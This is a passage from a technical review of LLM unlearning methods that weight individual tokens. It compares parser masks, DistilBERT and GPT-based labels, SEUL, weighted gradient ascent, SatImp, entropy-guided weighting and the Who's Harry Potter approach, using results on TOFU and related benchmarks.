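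Koh and colleagues found the same fault in a TOFU question about the main genre of the author Aysha Al-Hashim. The answer is "Love Inspired", but the parser masks also highlight words such as "author" and her name. A parser has no information about what the question asks for. Koh and colleagues object more broadly that parsers ignore context, which is slightly too strong because a parser does use the surrounding sentence to tell a noun from a verb. A simple fix would be to unmark every word that also appears in the question. In the Montenegro answer, this would reduce the nine marked nouns to five, three of them correct.

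Yüce and colleagues measured how well a noun mask picks out the target words in TOFU, using labels from a GPT model as the reference. Its AUC was about 0.67 or 0.68, where 0.5 is chance. For a hard mask,

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1 + \mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}{2}$$

where TPR is the share of target tokens that the mask selects and FPR the share of ordinary tokens. An AUC of 0.675 means that the two shares differ by 35 percentage points. A mask that caught 80% of the target tokens, for example, would also catch 45% of the ordinary ones.

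In training, the parser masks gave no consistent improvement over equal weights. Koh and colleagues combined the masks with gradient ascent and a retain loss on TOFU's 10% split. In the table, the first number in each cell is the negative base-10 logarithm of forget quality, which must be below 1.3 to count as meaningful forgetting. The second is the percentage of model utility lost.

| Model | Equal weights | Named entities | Nouns |
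|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.6 / 4.3% | 8.0 / 3.9% | 2.8 / 3.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4.7 / 4.4% | 7.2 / 5.3% | 7.2 / 5.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | 6.2 / 1.3% | 5.7 / −2.1% | 8.4 / 0.1% |

No run reached the threshold. The masks worsened forget quality in five of the six comparisons and preserved some utility in four, so overall they seem to have traded forgetting for utility.

The probabilities of the hand-labelled target tokens support the same conclusion. On the 5% split, a retrained Llama-3.2-1B gave these tokens an average probability of 0.38. Unlearning with equal weights lowered the average to 0.31, which is over-forgetting, while the noun mask left it at 0.49 and the entity mask at 0.53.

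Yüce and colleagues tested Dong and colleagues' focused method with its own loss on the 10% split, and the result depended heavily on the measure. Extraction strength on the forget set fell from 0.71 to 0.05, so the model could hardly recite the answers any more. But when a language model judged the replies to paraphrased questions, the worst-case score for remaining knowledge fell by only 41%, so much of the information remained. The noun mask may not be the only cause of these results, because the forget loss also differed from those of most competing methods.

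### Guessing hidden words

Zhou and colleagues offer two ways of labelling in their framework, Targeted Information Forgetting. One uses DistilBERT, a small model that can fill in words missing from a text. The procedure goes through the answer one word at a time:

1. Replace the word $y_i$ with a blank.
2. Give DistilBERT the question $x$ and the rest of the answer, $y_{\setminus i}$, and take its prediction for the blank.
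3. Call the word ordinary if the prediction is correct, and a target otherwise.

As a token weight, this is

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{DistilBERT}(x,\, y_{\setminus i}) = y_i \\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

DistilBERT came out years before TOFU, so its training data can't include the invented authors. It can therefore roughly substitute for the retrained model in the counterfactual definition, although it also uses the words after the blank. Its input includes the question, so it may copy a name repeated from there, whereas a parser would mark that name.

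The rule probably still makes several kinds of mistake. When "Waiter" is blank, "Waitress" remains next to it, so DistilBERT may guess the word, and half of the mother's profession would count as ordinary. "Respectable" would count as a target because it is hard to guess exactly, although it reveals nothing. "Predominantly" would also count as a target if DistilBERT guessed "mostly" instead. DistilBERT also splits rare words into pieces, and a single blank holds only one piece. Unless the program inserts several blanks, an unusual surname may therefore count as a target even when it appears in the question.

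### Written instructions for a GPT model

In the other approach, ChatGPT-4o reads each question and answer and lists the target words. Under its instructions, these words should answer the question directly and together give a complete answer. Examples include places, occupations and technical terms. ChatGPT should include the author's name only if the question asks for it, and should leave out "father" and "mother" if the question is about their occupations. These rules address the parser's mistakes in the Montenegro answer and should leave only the professions. The rules define target words by meaning, but because they refer to authors' names, a developer would have to adapt them for other forget sets.

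Zhou and colleagues labelled the 1% split three times with the same instructions. They compared each pair of runs using the Jaccard index, the number of words both runs marked divided by the number at least one run marked. The scores were 0.87, 0.89 and 0.91, so the labels are fairly stable. In each pair, roughly one in ten of the marked words was marked in only one run.

An appendix compares the two approaches on TOFU's 5% split by unlearning with each set of labels. The GPT labels consistently gave higher forget quality than the DistilBERT labels. They also preserved more utility with gradient ascent, SimNPO (a version of NPO that needs no reference model), KTO (a related loss that also uses an "I don't know" reply), and Zhou and colleagues' own loss. The comparison covers only the unlearned models, so it doesn't show which words DistilBERT mislabeled.

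Zhou and colleagues also compared the GPT labels with no labels. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B, which had a utility of 0.76 before unlearning.

| Forget loss | Forget quality, all words | Forget quality, GPT labels | Utility, all words | Utility, GPT labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.57 |
| NPO | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| SimNPO | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.36 |
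| Gradient ascent + retain loss | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| NPO + retain loss | 0.22 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| SimNPO + retain loss | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| KTO + retain loss | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.73 | 0.08 |

The labels improved utility most without a retain loss. With one, they added little or no utility for NPO and SimNPO, but they raised forget quality from 0.22 to 0.79 under NPO, which had already passed the 0.05 threshold without labels. Under SimNPO, forget quality rose from 0.00 to 0.07, just above the threshold. The labels can also reduce utility, which collapsed when Zhou and colleagues added them to KTO with a retain loss. On Llama-3.2-3B, adding them to NPO with a retain loss raised forget quality from 0.22 to 0.71 but lowered utility from 0.60 to 0.44.

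Part of the variation comes from the forget losses. Yüce and colleagues used the same GPT labels as oracle labels on Llama-3.2-1B. They scored each model by the percentage of judged knowledge it lost on the forget set minus the percentage it lost on the retain set. Gradient ascent with the GPT labels scored 39.5. A saturating loss, which stops updating the model on tokens it has already forgotten, scored 41.5 without labels and 86.2 with them. Good labels therefore helped a lot in this experiment, but only with the saturating loss.

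Labeled spans can also be narrowed further. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) takes spans from DistilBERT or GPT-4 and applies its forget loss only to the first $N$ tokens of each. With a small $N$, this would target "Opt" and leave the rest of "Optometrist" alone, which avoids most of the harm of teaching the model to misspell the word. But a span may contain a second fact after those tokens, which the loss would miss.

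### Privacy, cost and long documents

Yüce and colleagues object that labels from a large language model are expensive at scale and create privacy risks that contradict the purpose of unlearning. People who want their address removed from one company's model may not want that company to send it to another company. Cong and colleagues' method calls an external model at least twice for every forget example, once to extract the facts and once to write replacements. Both calls include the original question and answer.

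The privacy objection is weaker for published material. Sending a chapter of *Harry Potter* to a GPT model reveals no private information, although it may raise copyright questions.

Developers can label private text with tools that run on their own machines, such as spaCy and DistilBERT. On TOFU, DistilBERT's labels gave worse results than GPT's. But DistilBERT dates from 2019 and is very small by current standards, and a developer could give the same written instructions to a much larger open-weight model running locally.

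There is some indirect evidence that even a small local model could mark target spans. Cong and colleagues used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, an open model with three billion parameters, to judge whether answers still leaked the target facts. Its judgments gave forgetting rates of 5% for the original model and 88% for the unlearned one, close to the main evaluator's 2% and 89%. However, recognising a leak is easier than marking the target, because the judge is given the reference answer. Similar averages also don't prove that the two evaluators agreed on individual answers.

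The people who request deletion could also mark the text themselves, since they often know exactly what is private. SEUL accepts spans chosen in advance. The annotators in its coverage study marked fewer than two spans per passage, which would be little work for a single request but a lot for a large forget set. Any set of labels is a compact list of the secrets the model should lose, so a developer should protect it and delete it after training.

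Labelling time is a weaker objection at the scale of current benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues report that ChatGPT-4o took several minutes on TOFU and that DistilBERT took a few hours on a server for the much larger MUSE collection. DistilBERT makes a separate prediction for every word, so its running time grows with the length of the text. Cong and colleagues note that a developer can do the labelling once, in parallel, and store the results.

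Zhou and colleagues used DistilBERT for MUSE because of document length. A single sample in MUSE's books task has about 175,000 words, or more than 200,000 tokens, and ChatGPT-4o could take in only 128,000 tokens at a time. But DistilBERT reads at most 512 tokens at once, so the book has to be split for it too, and a GPT model could have labelled the same pieces. Splitting a book loses some context, such as whether a fact appeared in an earlier chapter, but it lets either model process the whole book.

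A bigger problem with books is deciding what the annotator should mark. Zhou and colleagues consider SEUL's focus on continuous spans of personal information too rigid for copyrighted text and scattered targets. SEUL's loss accepts any number of spans, including single tokens, so the limitation comes mainly from the instructions to ChatGPT. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit in their own framework, which they expect to struggle with the kind of hazardous science WMDP tests, where the knowledge may be spread across many texts and not contained in any particular words.

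## Using the model's own probabilities to weight tokens

Several methods compute token weights from the probabilities assigned by the model that is unlearning the document, rather than from the output of annotators, parsers or word-guessing models. Every training step already computes these probabilities, so using them adds almost no computation and sends no private text to anyone else.

Such a weight can give more weight to tokens that probably carry the target information (importance), and it can reduce a token's weight as the model forgets it (saturation). People easily confuse the two because both favour some tokens over others. For example, Wang, Zhou and colleagues credited NPO's weight with favouring examples that the model can forget with little harm to other data, while Yang and colleagues found that it mainly slows unlearning as the model forgets.

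A low probability $p$ can also be a reason to raise a token's weight or to lower it. Names and dates are usually harder to predict than "her" or "the", so weighting by importance means giving low-$p$ tokens a high weight. But tokens the model has already forgotten also have low $p$, and accounting for saturation means giving those a low weight.

### Selecting improbable tokens

SEUL, which applies gradient ascent only to marked spans, can choose the spans without an annotator. Wang, Zeng and colleagues reason that private information is rarely common knowledge, so a model will have seen it seldom in training and will find it hard to predict. Their rule selects every token whose log-probability under the original model is below a threshold $a$:

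$$\mathrm{Select}(x,a) = \{\,x_t : \log p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}) < a\,\}$$

The threshold can be a fixed number or the average log-probability of the tokens in the document. The rule then also selects any single token that sits between two selected ones, because the middle of a word or phrase is often easy to predict from its beginning. The resulting hard mask stays the same throughout unlearning, so it weights tokens by importance but not by saturation.

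Wang, Zeng and colleagues compared SEUL, which uses this rule, with gradient ascent on whole passages. Each model had to forget 32 memorised passages, and both methods stopped at the same forgetting threshold. On Llama-2-7B, perplexity on dialogue data rose from 9.0 to 21.0 with full gradient ascent and to 16.3 with SEUL. Average accuracy on the eight classification tasks fell from 56.9% to 52.1% with full gradient ascent and to 53.6% with SEUL. On Mistral-7B, perplexity rose from 9.1 to 19.8 with full gradient ascent and to 17.0 with SEUL. Selecting tokens was therefore useful, avoiding about 40% of the increase in Llama's perplexity, but most of the damage remained.

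One reason may be that the mask did little to protect the unselected tokens. Before unlearning, Llama's top guess was correct for 73% of the tokens in the forget passages. In the sample that people also labelled, the rule marked about 14% of the text. If it marked a similar share of the forget passages, and only the predictions for marked tokens had changed, accuracy couldn't have fallen below about 59%. Accuracy fell to 14%, lower than the 29% after full gradient ascent.

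The rule did protect the statement about Trump's presidency that the experimenters planted, because the model assigned its tokens probabilities above the threshold. The rule would also protect a phone number that the model had memorized, for the same reason.

### Stopping once a token is forgotten

Weighted gradient ascent is the fading token weight that kept Llama-2-7B useful on TOFU's 5% split. Wang, Zhou and colleagues multiply each token's loss by a power of its current probability, written here as $p_t$:

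$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WGA}}(\theta) = \sum_t w_t \log p_t, \qquad w_t = p_t^{\beta}$$

With $\beta = 0$ this is ordinary gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$ the weight cancels the factor $1/p$ in the gradient of $\log p$, so each step lowers the probability itself instead of its logarithm. In a run of plain gradient ascent, $1/p$ exceeded $10^{17}$ by about step 30, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the over-forgetting to this factor. They describe the weight as a form of early stopping. A larger $\beta$ stops unlearning sooner, and a very large one can stop it before the model has forgotten enough.

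The weight changes during training. Koh and colleagues apply a stop-gradient to it, so the program recomputes the weight at every step but treats it as a constant when differentiating the loss. The gradient on the token's own logit is then $p^\beta(1-p)$, which always lowers the logit and shrinks as $p$ approaches 0.

Yüce and colleagues instead make the factor part of the loss, so the gradient also passes through it. The loss of one token becomes

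$$\ell(p) = p^{\beta}\log p$$

Its derivative is $p^{\beta-1}(1+\beta\log p)$, which is zero when $\log p = -1/\beta$. The loss therefore has its minimum at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, where $p^\beta = e^{-1}$ and

$$\ell_{\min} = e^{-1}\cdot\left(-\frac{1}{\beta}\right) = -\frac{1}{e\beta}$$

The saturated loss has a minimum, and training on it raises a token's probability again if the probability falls below that point. The loss for plain gradient ascent has no minimum. The table compares the two losses for $\beta = 1$, where the saturated loss reaches its minimum at $p = 0.37$.

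| Probability $p$ | Push with a constant weight | Push with the saturated loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.250 | 0.077 |
| 0.37 | 0.233 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.090 | −0.117 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | −0.036 |

The same $\beta$ can thus have very different effects depending on the loss. Wang, Zhou and colleagues use $\beta = 5$ on the 1% and 5% splits and $\beta = 7$ on the 10% split. In the saturated loss, $\beta = 5$ would put the minimum at a probability of 0.82, so the model would hardly forget anything. That loss needs a small $\beta$. Setting $\beta = 0.5$ puts the minimum at 0.14, and $\beta = 0.2$ puts it at 0.007.

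On the 10% split, Llama-2-7B started with an extraction strength of 0.83 on both the forget set and the retained authors. Wang, Zhou and colleagues' weighted gradient ascent reduced it to 0.03 on the forget set and 0.66 on the retained authors. Unweighted gradient ascent reduced both to 0. NPO reduced them to 0.14 and 0.13, so it damaged retained answers as much as the ones it was supposed to remove.

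They also applied NPO's weight to each token separately, comparing the token's probability with its value before unlearning:

$$w_t = \frac{2\,p_t^{\beta}}{p_t^{\beta} + p_{\mathrm{ref},t}^{\beta}}$$

The token-level weight reached 0.02 on the forget set and 0.45 on retained authors, a large improvement over the answer-level weight. Every token starts with a weight of exactly 1, so the weights can't determine in advance which tokens to target. The gain must come from ending unlearning separately for each token.

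The NPO baseline in that comparison may be unusually weak. On the same split but with a different retain loss, Yang and colleagues got scores of 0.10 on the forget set and 0.64 on retained authors with NPO. In their experiment, weighted gradient ascent retained about as much (0.65) but forgot far more (0.003).

Low extraction strength can also overstate how much the model has forgotten. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) lists weighted gradient ascent among the methods that still produce "spurious unlearning". Similarly, Yüce and colleagues found that weighted gradient ascent on Llama-3.2-1B reduced extraction strength on the forget set from 0.71 to 0.06. But when a language model judged the answers to reworded questions, the worst-case score for remaining knowledge fell by only 50%.

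### Combining importance with saturation

To compare the two purposes directly, Yang and colleagues used their hand labels for TOFU. Their importance weight was 0.7 for labelled tokens and 0.3 for all others, and it never changed during training. Their saturation weight ignored the labels:

$$w_t = \frac{p_t}{p_t + 1}$$

They also tried the product of the two, with importance weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The table gives the extraction strengths for the 1% split.

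| Weight | Phi-1.5, retain set | Phi-1.5, forget set | Llama-2-7B, retain set | Llama-2-7B, forget set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Importance | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.408 | 0.092 |
| Saturation | 0.128 | 0.006 | 0.386 | 0.057 |
| Product | 0.171 | 0.033 | 0.428 | 0.065 |

In these results, weighting by importance preserved more of the retained answers, and weighting by saturation removed more of the forget set. Yang and colleagues state the opposite in their discussion. They also conclude that saturation is more effective overall, which the table doesn't clearly support. The product of the two weights retained the most on both models but forgot less than saturation alone.

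The experiment is also a weak test of importance, because ordinary tokens kept 43% of the weight of the labelled ones and the loss never saturated. When Yüce and colleagues combined a saturating loss with hard labels from a GPT model, the improvement was much larger than with either alone.

Yang and colleagues then looked for a substitute for the hand labels. They ranked the tokens of each answer by probability and found labelled tokens more often among the improbable ones. This led them to a simple importance weight, the mirror image of weighted gradient ascent:

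$$w_t = (1-p_t)^{\beta}$$

The training itself may have caused part of that link. The ranks were recorded over the whole unlearning run, in which labelled tokens received more than twice the weight of the others and so should have fallen in the ranking. Koh and colleagues' scores, computed before unlearning, also show a link with the hand labels, but only a moderate one.

Used alone, the importance weight also aggravates the main fault of gradient ascent. A token's weight grows as the model forgets it, and the push becomes $(1-p)^{\beta+1}$, which is strongest when there is nothing left to forget. SatImp, the method that Yang and colleagues finally propose, therefore multiplies the two weights:

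$$w_t = p_t^{\beta_1}(1-p_t)^{\beta_2}$$

Setting the derivative of $\log w_t$ to zero gives $\beta_1/p = \beta_2/(1-p)$, so the weight peaks at

$$p = \frac{\beta_1}{\beta_1+\beta_2}$$

Koh and colleagues set $\beta_1 = 5$ and $\beta_2 = 1$, so the weight peaks at a token probability of 5/6, or about 0.83. Tokens that the model predicts with near certainty get little weight, and so do tokens it has already forgotten. The weight at the peak is only 0.067, so the forget loss needs a large multiplier to have any effect. In their experiments on the 10% split, they multiplied it by 15 for Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 0.1 for plain gradient ascent.

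SatImp is more similar to weighted gradient ascent than it looks from its formula. The gradient at the logit in gradient ascent already includes a factor of $1-p$, so weighted gradient ascent with $\beta = 5$ has a logit gradient of size $p^5(1-p)$, which is the same expression as SatImp's weight. SatImp's logit gradient has size $p^5(1-p)^2$, so it peaks at $p = 0.71$ instead of $0.83$.

SatImp and weighted gradient ascent perform similarly on TOFU. On Llama-2-7B and the 10% split, extraction strength on retained authors was 0.667 for SatImp and 0.647 for weighted gradient ascent. On the forget set, it was 0.015 for SatImp and 0.003 for weighted gradient ascent. Model utility was 0.63 for both. On the 1% and 5% splits, SatImp again retained slightly more and forgot slightly less.

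SatImp does much worse on forget quality. On the 5% split, its score fell from $10^{-14}$ before unlearning to $2\times10^{-17}$ afterwards, so by this measure unlearning moved the model even further from the retrained one. NPO just passed the 0.05 threshold. Yang and colleagues dismiss the score because it measures only the difference from the retrained model, and they suggest that SatImp forgets more than that standard requires. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants the text gone, but it is over-forgetting if the goal is a model that behaves as if it had never read the text.

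### Weighting by uncertainty

All the weights so far depend only on the probability of the correct token. Koh and colleagues also use the probabilities of its competitors. They expect a model to have little doubt about a word like "the", while a name could have been many other names. Their method, entropy-guided token weighting (ETW), measures this uncertainty at each position as the entropy over the whole vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$:

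$$H_t = -\sum_{v\in\mathcal{V}} p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})\log p_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})$$

It then scales the entropies so that the weights in an answer of $n$ tokens add up to $n$:

$$w_t = \frac{n\,H_t}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} H_j}$$

The average weight is always 1, so ETW redistributes the forget loss within an answer without changing its scale. As with weighted gradient ascent, the program updates the weights during training but treats them as constants in the gradient.

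Entropy can differ widely between tokens with the same $p$. If the correct token has a probability of 0.8 and one other token has the remaining 0.2, the entropy is 0.50. If the remaining 0.2 is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the entropy is 2.80.

The next table shows every weight for three tokens from the Montenegro answer. The probabilities are invented, and the weights are calculated as if these three tokens were the complete answer. "Her" has a probability of 0.99 and one alternative. "Worked" and "Opt" both have a probability of 0.80, but "worked" has one alternative, such as "was", while "Opt" has 20, all other professions with a probability of 0.01 each.

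| | "her" | "worked" | "Opt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Log-probability | −0.01 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Entropy | 0.06 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| SEUL, average as threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted gradient ascent, $p^5$ | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Importance, $1-p$ | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| SatImp, $p^5(1-p)$ | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| ETW | 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.99 |

Weighted gradient ascent gives the most weight to "her", as expected from a weight designed as a brake. SEUL, the importance weight and SatImp give more weight to the two less certain tokens, but they can't distinguish a profession from a verb with the same probability. Only ETW gives "Opt" the highest weight.

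However, ETW's formula has no term for whether the model has forgotten a token enough. Suppose unlearning reduces the probability of "Opt" from 0.80 to 0.50 and the other 20 professions share the rest equally. The entropy then rises from 1.10 to 2.19, so the token's weight tends to grow as the model forgets it. Normalisation limits this growth, and the weight can shrink again if one wrong profession becomes dominant. Koh and colleagues found that the overall distribution of weights stayed similar over ten epochs.

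### ETW's results on TOFU

Koh and colleagues compared ETW with the other weights on TOFU, using the same retain loss. The table covers the 10% split. The forget-quality columns again give the negative base-10 logarithm of forget quality, which must be below 1.3. The last column gives the average probability that Llama-3.2-1B assigns to the hand-labelled target tokens.

| Method | Forget quality, 1B | Utility lost, 1B | Forget quality, Llama-2-7B | Utility lost, Llama-2-7B | Target probability, 1B |
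|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0 | 1.1% | 0 | 2.3% | 0.415 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.6 | 4.3% | 6.2 | 1.3% | 0.578 |
| NPO | 1.0 | 6.6% | 0.3 | 6.3% | 0.568 |
| Weighted gradient ascent | 2.3 | 5.4% | 7.2 | 1.7% | 0.422 |
| SatImp | 2.9 | 5.3% | 4.2 | 2.5% | 0.499 |
| ETW | 0.5 | 3.5% | 2.0 | 1.8% | 0.415 |

On the 1B model, only ETW and NPO passed the threshold, and ETW lost about half as much utility as NPO. ETW also brought PrivLeak to −10, compared with −39 for NPO, so it left less evidence that the forget set had been in the training data. Results were similar on Llama-3.2-3B, where ETW beat NPO on both forget quality and utility.

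ETW did not keep this lead on Llama-2-7B, where NPO had a p-value of about 0.47 and ETW had 0.01, short of the 0.05 threshold. ETW again lost less utility, but a developer who needs the model to match a retrained one would have to choose NPO. The differences in forgetting were less consistent on the smaller splits, and NPO had better forget quality than ETW on the 5% split for all three models.

After ETW, the average target probability was 0.415, the same as in the retrained model, so on average ETW neither over-forgot nor under-forgot. The averages could still hide large differences between individual tokens. Weighted gradient ascent came almost as close, at 0.422, but failed the forget-quality test. On the 3B model, ETW left the average at 0.471, compared with 0.422 for the retrained model, and token-level NPO came closer.

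Koh and colleagues' tuning may favour ETW. For each method, they looked for settings that gave a low product of the forget-quality figure and the utility lost. For the rival methods, they mainly varied the strength of the forget loss and took the exponents from earlier work. For ETW, they also tuned a temperature for each model and split, which controls how flat the predicted probabilities are before the program computes the entropy. The best temperature ranged from 0.7 to 1.5, and forget quality was sensitive to it. Computing forget quality requires a retrained model, so a developer without one couldn't tune the temperature this way.

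Yüce and colleagues ran their own comparison on Llama-3.2-1B and the 10% split, tuning every method with the same automated search. On the forgetting-minus-damage score they used to test the GPT labels, SEUL reached 35.6, ETW 39.4, weighted gradient ascent 41.5 and SatImp 60.7. SEUL and ETW, which combine a form of importance with plain gradient ascent, scored slightly below weighted gradient ascent, even though it is worse than chance at finding target tokens. SatImp, which combines importance with a brake, did much better. Each figure comes from a single run, so the small gap between ETW and weighted gradient ascent may be noise, but SatImp's lead is unlikely to be.

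### Whether memorised facts look uncertain

SEUL, SatImp and ETW all rely on target tokens being harder to predict than ordinary ones. This is plausible for a model that has never read the forget document. But developers want to unlearn facts that a model has learned well, and it may predict the tokens in those facts with near certainty.

Measurements support this worry. Koh and colleagues found that, before unlearning, the average target probability was 0.957 on the 1B model and 0.985 on the 3B model. *Enhanced Masked Diffusion Unlearning* (Garber and Tirer, 2026) tested a different kind of language model, which fills in hidden positions using the text on both sides. After training on TOFU, the model gave the tokens of the forget answers an average probability of 0.960, and 77% of them were above 0.99. Both figures include ordinary words, so they don't show that targets are as predictable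 as the rest, but probabilities this high leave little range for telling them apart.

In the three-token example, suppose the model has memorised the father's profession. "Opt" now has a probability of 0.99, and the 20 other professions share the remaining 0.01. SEUL selects only "worked". The importance weight and SatImp treat "Opt" exactly like "her". ETW assigns weights of 0.26 to "her", 2.34 to "worked" and 0.40 to "Opt", so most of the forget loss goes to a verb that reveals nothing.

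Defenders of these methods can reply that a target needs only a somewhat lower probability than the words around it, because SEUL's average threshold and ETW's normalisation both compare tokens within the same document. SEUL's results offer some support. Before unlearning, the top guess of GPT-Neo 1.3B was right for 91% of all tokens in the forget passages but for 82% of those that ChatGPT had marked as sensitive. The four other models also predicted sensitive tokens less well than the text as a whole. Memorisation narrows the difference without removing it, but a rule that looks for wrong or low-confidence guesses would still miss many of the sensitive tokens.

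Raising the temperature can make small differences more visible because it gives improbable competitors a larger share of the probability. "Opt" has twenty such competitors, while "her" and "worked" have one each. The next table repeats the calculation at a temperature of 1.5, which Koh and colleagues used for both smaller models on the 10% split.

| | "her" | "worked" | memorised "Opt" |
|---|---|---|---|
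| Probability | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| ETW weight, temperature 1 | 0.26 | 2.34 | 0.40 |
| ETW weight, temperature 1.5 | 0.37 | 1.22 | 1.41 |
| Push under gradient ascent | 0.010 | 0.200 | 0.010 |
| Push under ETW, temperature 1.5 | 0.004 | 0.244 | 0.014 |

At the higher temperature, "Opt" has the largest weight again. This depends on the memorised model still giving some probability to the alternatives, which it may not do for every fact. A surname could have thousands of low-probability alternatives or hardly any, depending on how the model was trained.

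A higher weight also doesn't guarantee a stronger push. Temperature affects only the weight, so the gradient still contains the factor $1-p$, which is 0.01 for a memorised token. In the example, ETW initially pushes "worked" about 17 times as hard as "Opt", only slightly less than the 20 times under plain gradient ascent. ETW does push "Opt" almost four times as hard as "her", although the model assigns both the same probability.

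Garber and Tirer show how much a vanishing gradient can hinder unlearning. They trained their model to imitate the predictions of a frozen copy that wasn't given the question, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two predictions that depends on their order. With the trained model's prediction first, the gradient vanishes at near-certain tokens, and 36% of the answer tokens still had a probability above 0.9 after nine epochs. With the frozen copy's prediction first, the gradient stays large, and only 9% did. This suggests that memorised tokens need a suitable loss as well as a suitable weight.

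ETW evidently works despite its weak initial push, since it reduced the targets from 0.957 to 0.415 on the 1B model. Once a token's probability begins to fall, both $1-p$ and its entropy grow, so the push gets stronger. Meanwhile, the retain loss can repair ordinary words like "worked", which also occur in retained answers. But uniform gradient ascent with the same retain loss reduced the targets to 0.578, so the entropy weight accounts for only part of the fall.

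Two published figures show ETW giving weight to different words in the Montenegro answer, so its selection remains uncertain. In Koh and colleagues' figure, ETW highlights "Wait" and "Opt", the beginnings of the two professions. In Yüce and colleagues' figure, it puts much of its weight on "respectable", "both" and "had". The answer's author could easily have chosen other words in those places, so a model's predictions may be uncertain there even when they are certain for the professions.

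## Comparing predictions with and without the target knowledge

Several methods predict each token twice, once with the target knowledge and once without it, because a single prediction can't show why a token is easy or hard to predict. They then select the tokens whose probability changes. Without the knowledge, "Opt" should become much less likely, while "Her" should keep about the same probability.

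Comparing predictions with and without the target knowledge applies the counterfactual definition of a target, but it requires a prediction made without that knowledge. Since a retrained model isn't available, researchers either train a second model using less compute than retraining would take, or keep the same model and change part of its input.

### Who's Harry Potter?

*Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B forget the Harry Potter novels by training it towards a plausible alternative, the word that a model without the books would have predicted. The paper calls this the generic prediction. Eldan and Russinovich had found gradient ascent unpromising, partly because it damages ordinary phrases such as "My name is". Also, when the text names Harry's two best friends, the model gives nearly all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione", so lowering the probability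 of one name just raises the other's.

They had no model that knew less about the books, so they made one that knew more. They trained a copy of Llama on the books for three more epochs and compared its logits with the original's. A token whose logit rises after the extra reading is probably tied to the books, and the formula lowers it:

$$v_{\mathrm{generic}} = v_{\mathrm{original}} - \alpha\,\max\left(0,\ v_{\mathrm{reinforced}} - v_{\mathrm{original}}\right)$$

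The paper sets $\alpha = 5$. Suppose "Ron" has a logit of 10 in the original model and 11 in the reinforced copy, while "her" has 7 in both. The formula lowers "Ron" to 5 and leaves "her" at 7, so "her" becomes the generic prediction. The comparison works least well on text the model has memorised best, because further training may barely raise the logits. If "Ron" rises only from 10 to 10.2, the formula lowers it to 9, and it remains the top prediction.

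The other half of the method changes the input. Eldan and Russinovich used GPT-4 to compile a dictionary of about 1,500 distinctive terms from passages of the books, with generic replacements such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Jon" for "Harry". The original model predicts each next token of the altered text, and is then fine-tuned to make the same predictions on the unaltered text. When a name repeats, this can train the model to be inconsistent, for example by having a character already called Harry introduce himself as "Jon". To prevent this, they excluded later occurrences of a replaced term from the loss and lowered the logits of its replacement.

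The final labels combine the two halves. Nearly every token of the book has a label, and there is no mask. At most ordinary positions, the generic prediction is what the model would have predicted anyway, so training changes little there.

After 120 training steps, a score for familiarity with the books, based on GPT-4's assessment of 300 completions, fell from 0.290 to 0.007. No score on the seven general benchmarks fell by more than 2.6 percentage points. Comparing the two models contributed little to the forgetting. Without the dictionary, the method reduced familiarity far less at every setting and had no effect on simple prompts, such as one asking for Harry's best friends. The dictionary alone could match the combined method's familiarity score, but it did more damage to general performance. It lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, from 0.66 to 0.61, while the combined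 method hardly changed it.

Eldan and Russinovich reported a few leaks, such as "Hogwarts" in a list of fictional schools, and released the model so that others could look for more. *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo et al., 2024) found much more remaining knowledge. On its version of the familiarity test, the unlearned model still scored 77% lower than the original. But the unlearned model did slightly better than the original on short-answer trivia about the books, and nearly as well on two-choice questions. Simple classifiers could recover the answers to easy questions from its internal activations as accurately as from the original's. Fine-tuning it on 8,000 sentences, about a tenth of the series, brought its familiarity score close to the original's.

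Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity test favours the method, because it gives better scores to completions that avoid the books' special terms, which is what the training teaches. The model had learned to continue stories generically but could still answer questions about the books. It also lost familiarity with related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films.

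### Averaging over many replacements

Some of the failures came from details of the replacement. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, recast it as a question about cause and effect: what would the model predict if the person in the text had led a different life? If $e$ stands for one possible set of facts about that person, the answer is an average over all such sets:

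$$p(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_e p(y \mid x, e)\,p(e)$$

To estimate what the model would predict without the target knowledge, the revised method replaces the target's name in the text with another real person's name and tells the model to use facts about that person. It then moves any probability on the borrowed name back to the original name, which keeps the unlearned model from suddenly switching to another person, a fault of the original method. It repeats this with 20 names and averages the predictions.

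Replacing only one name also determines which facts the model unlearns. In a document about the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach, the model should forget that Wattenbach was born in Rantzau but still know that Rantzau is in Holstein. Because the altered text keeps its place names, the prediction for "Holstein" barely changes.

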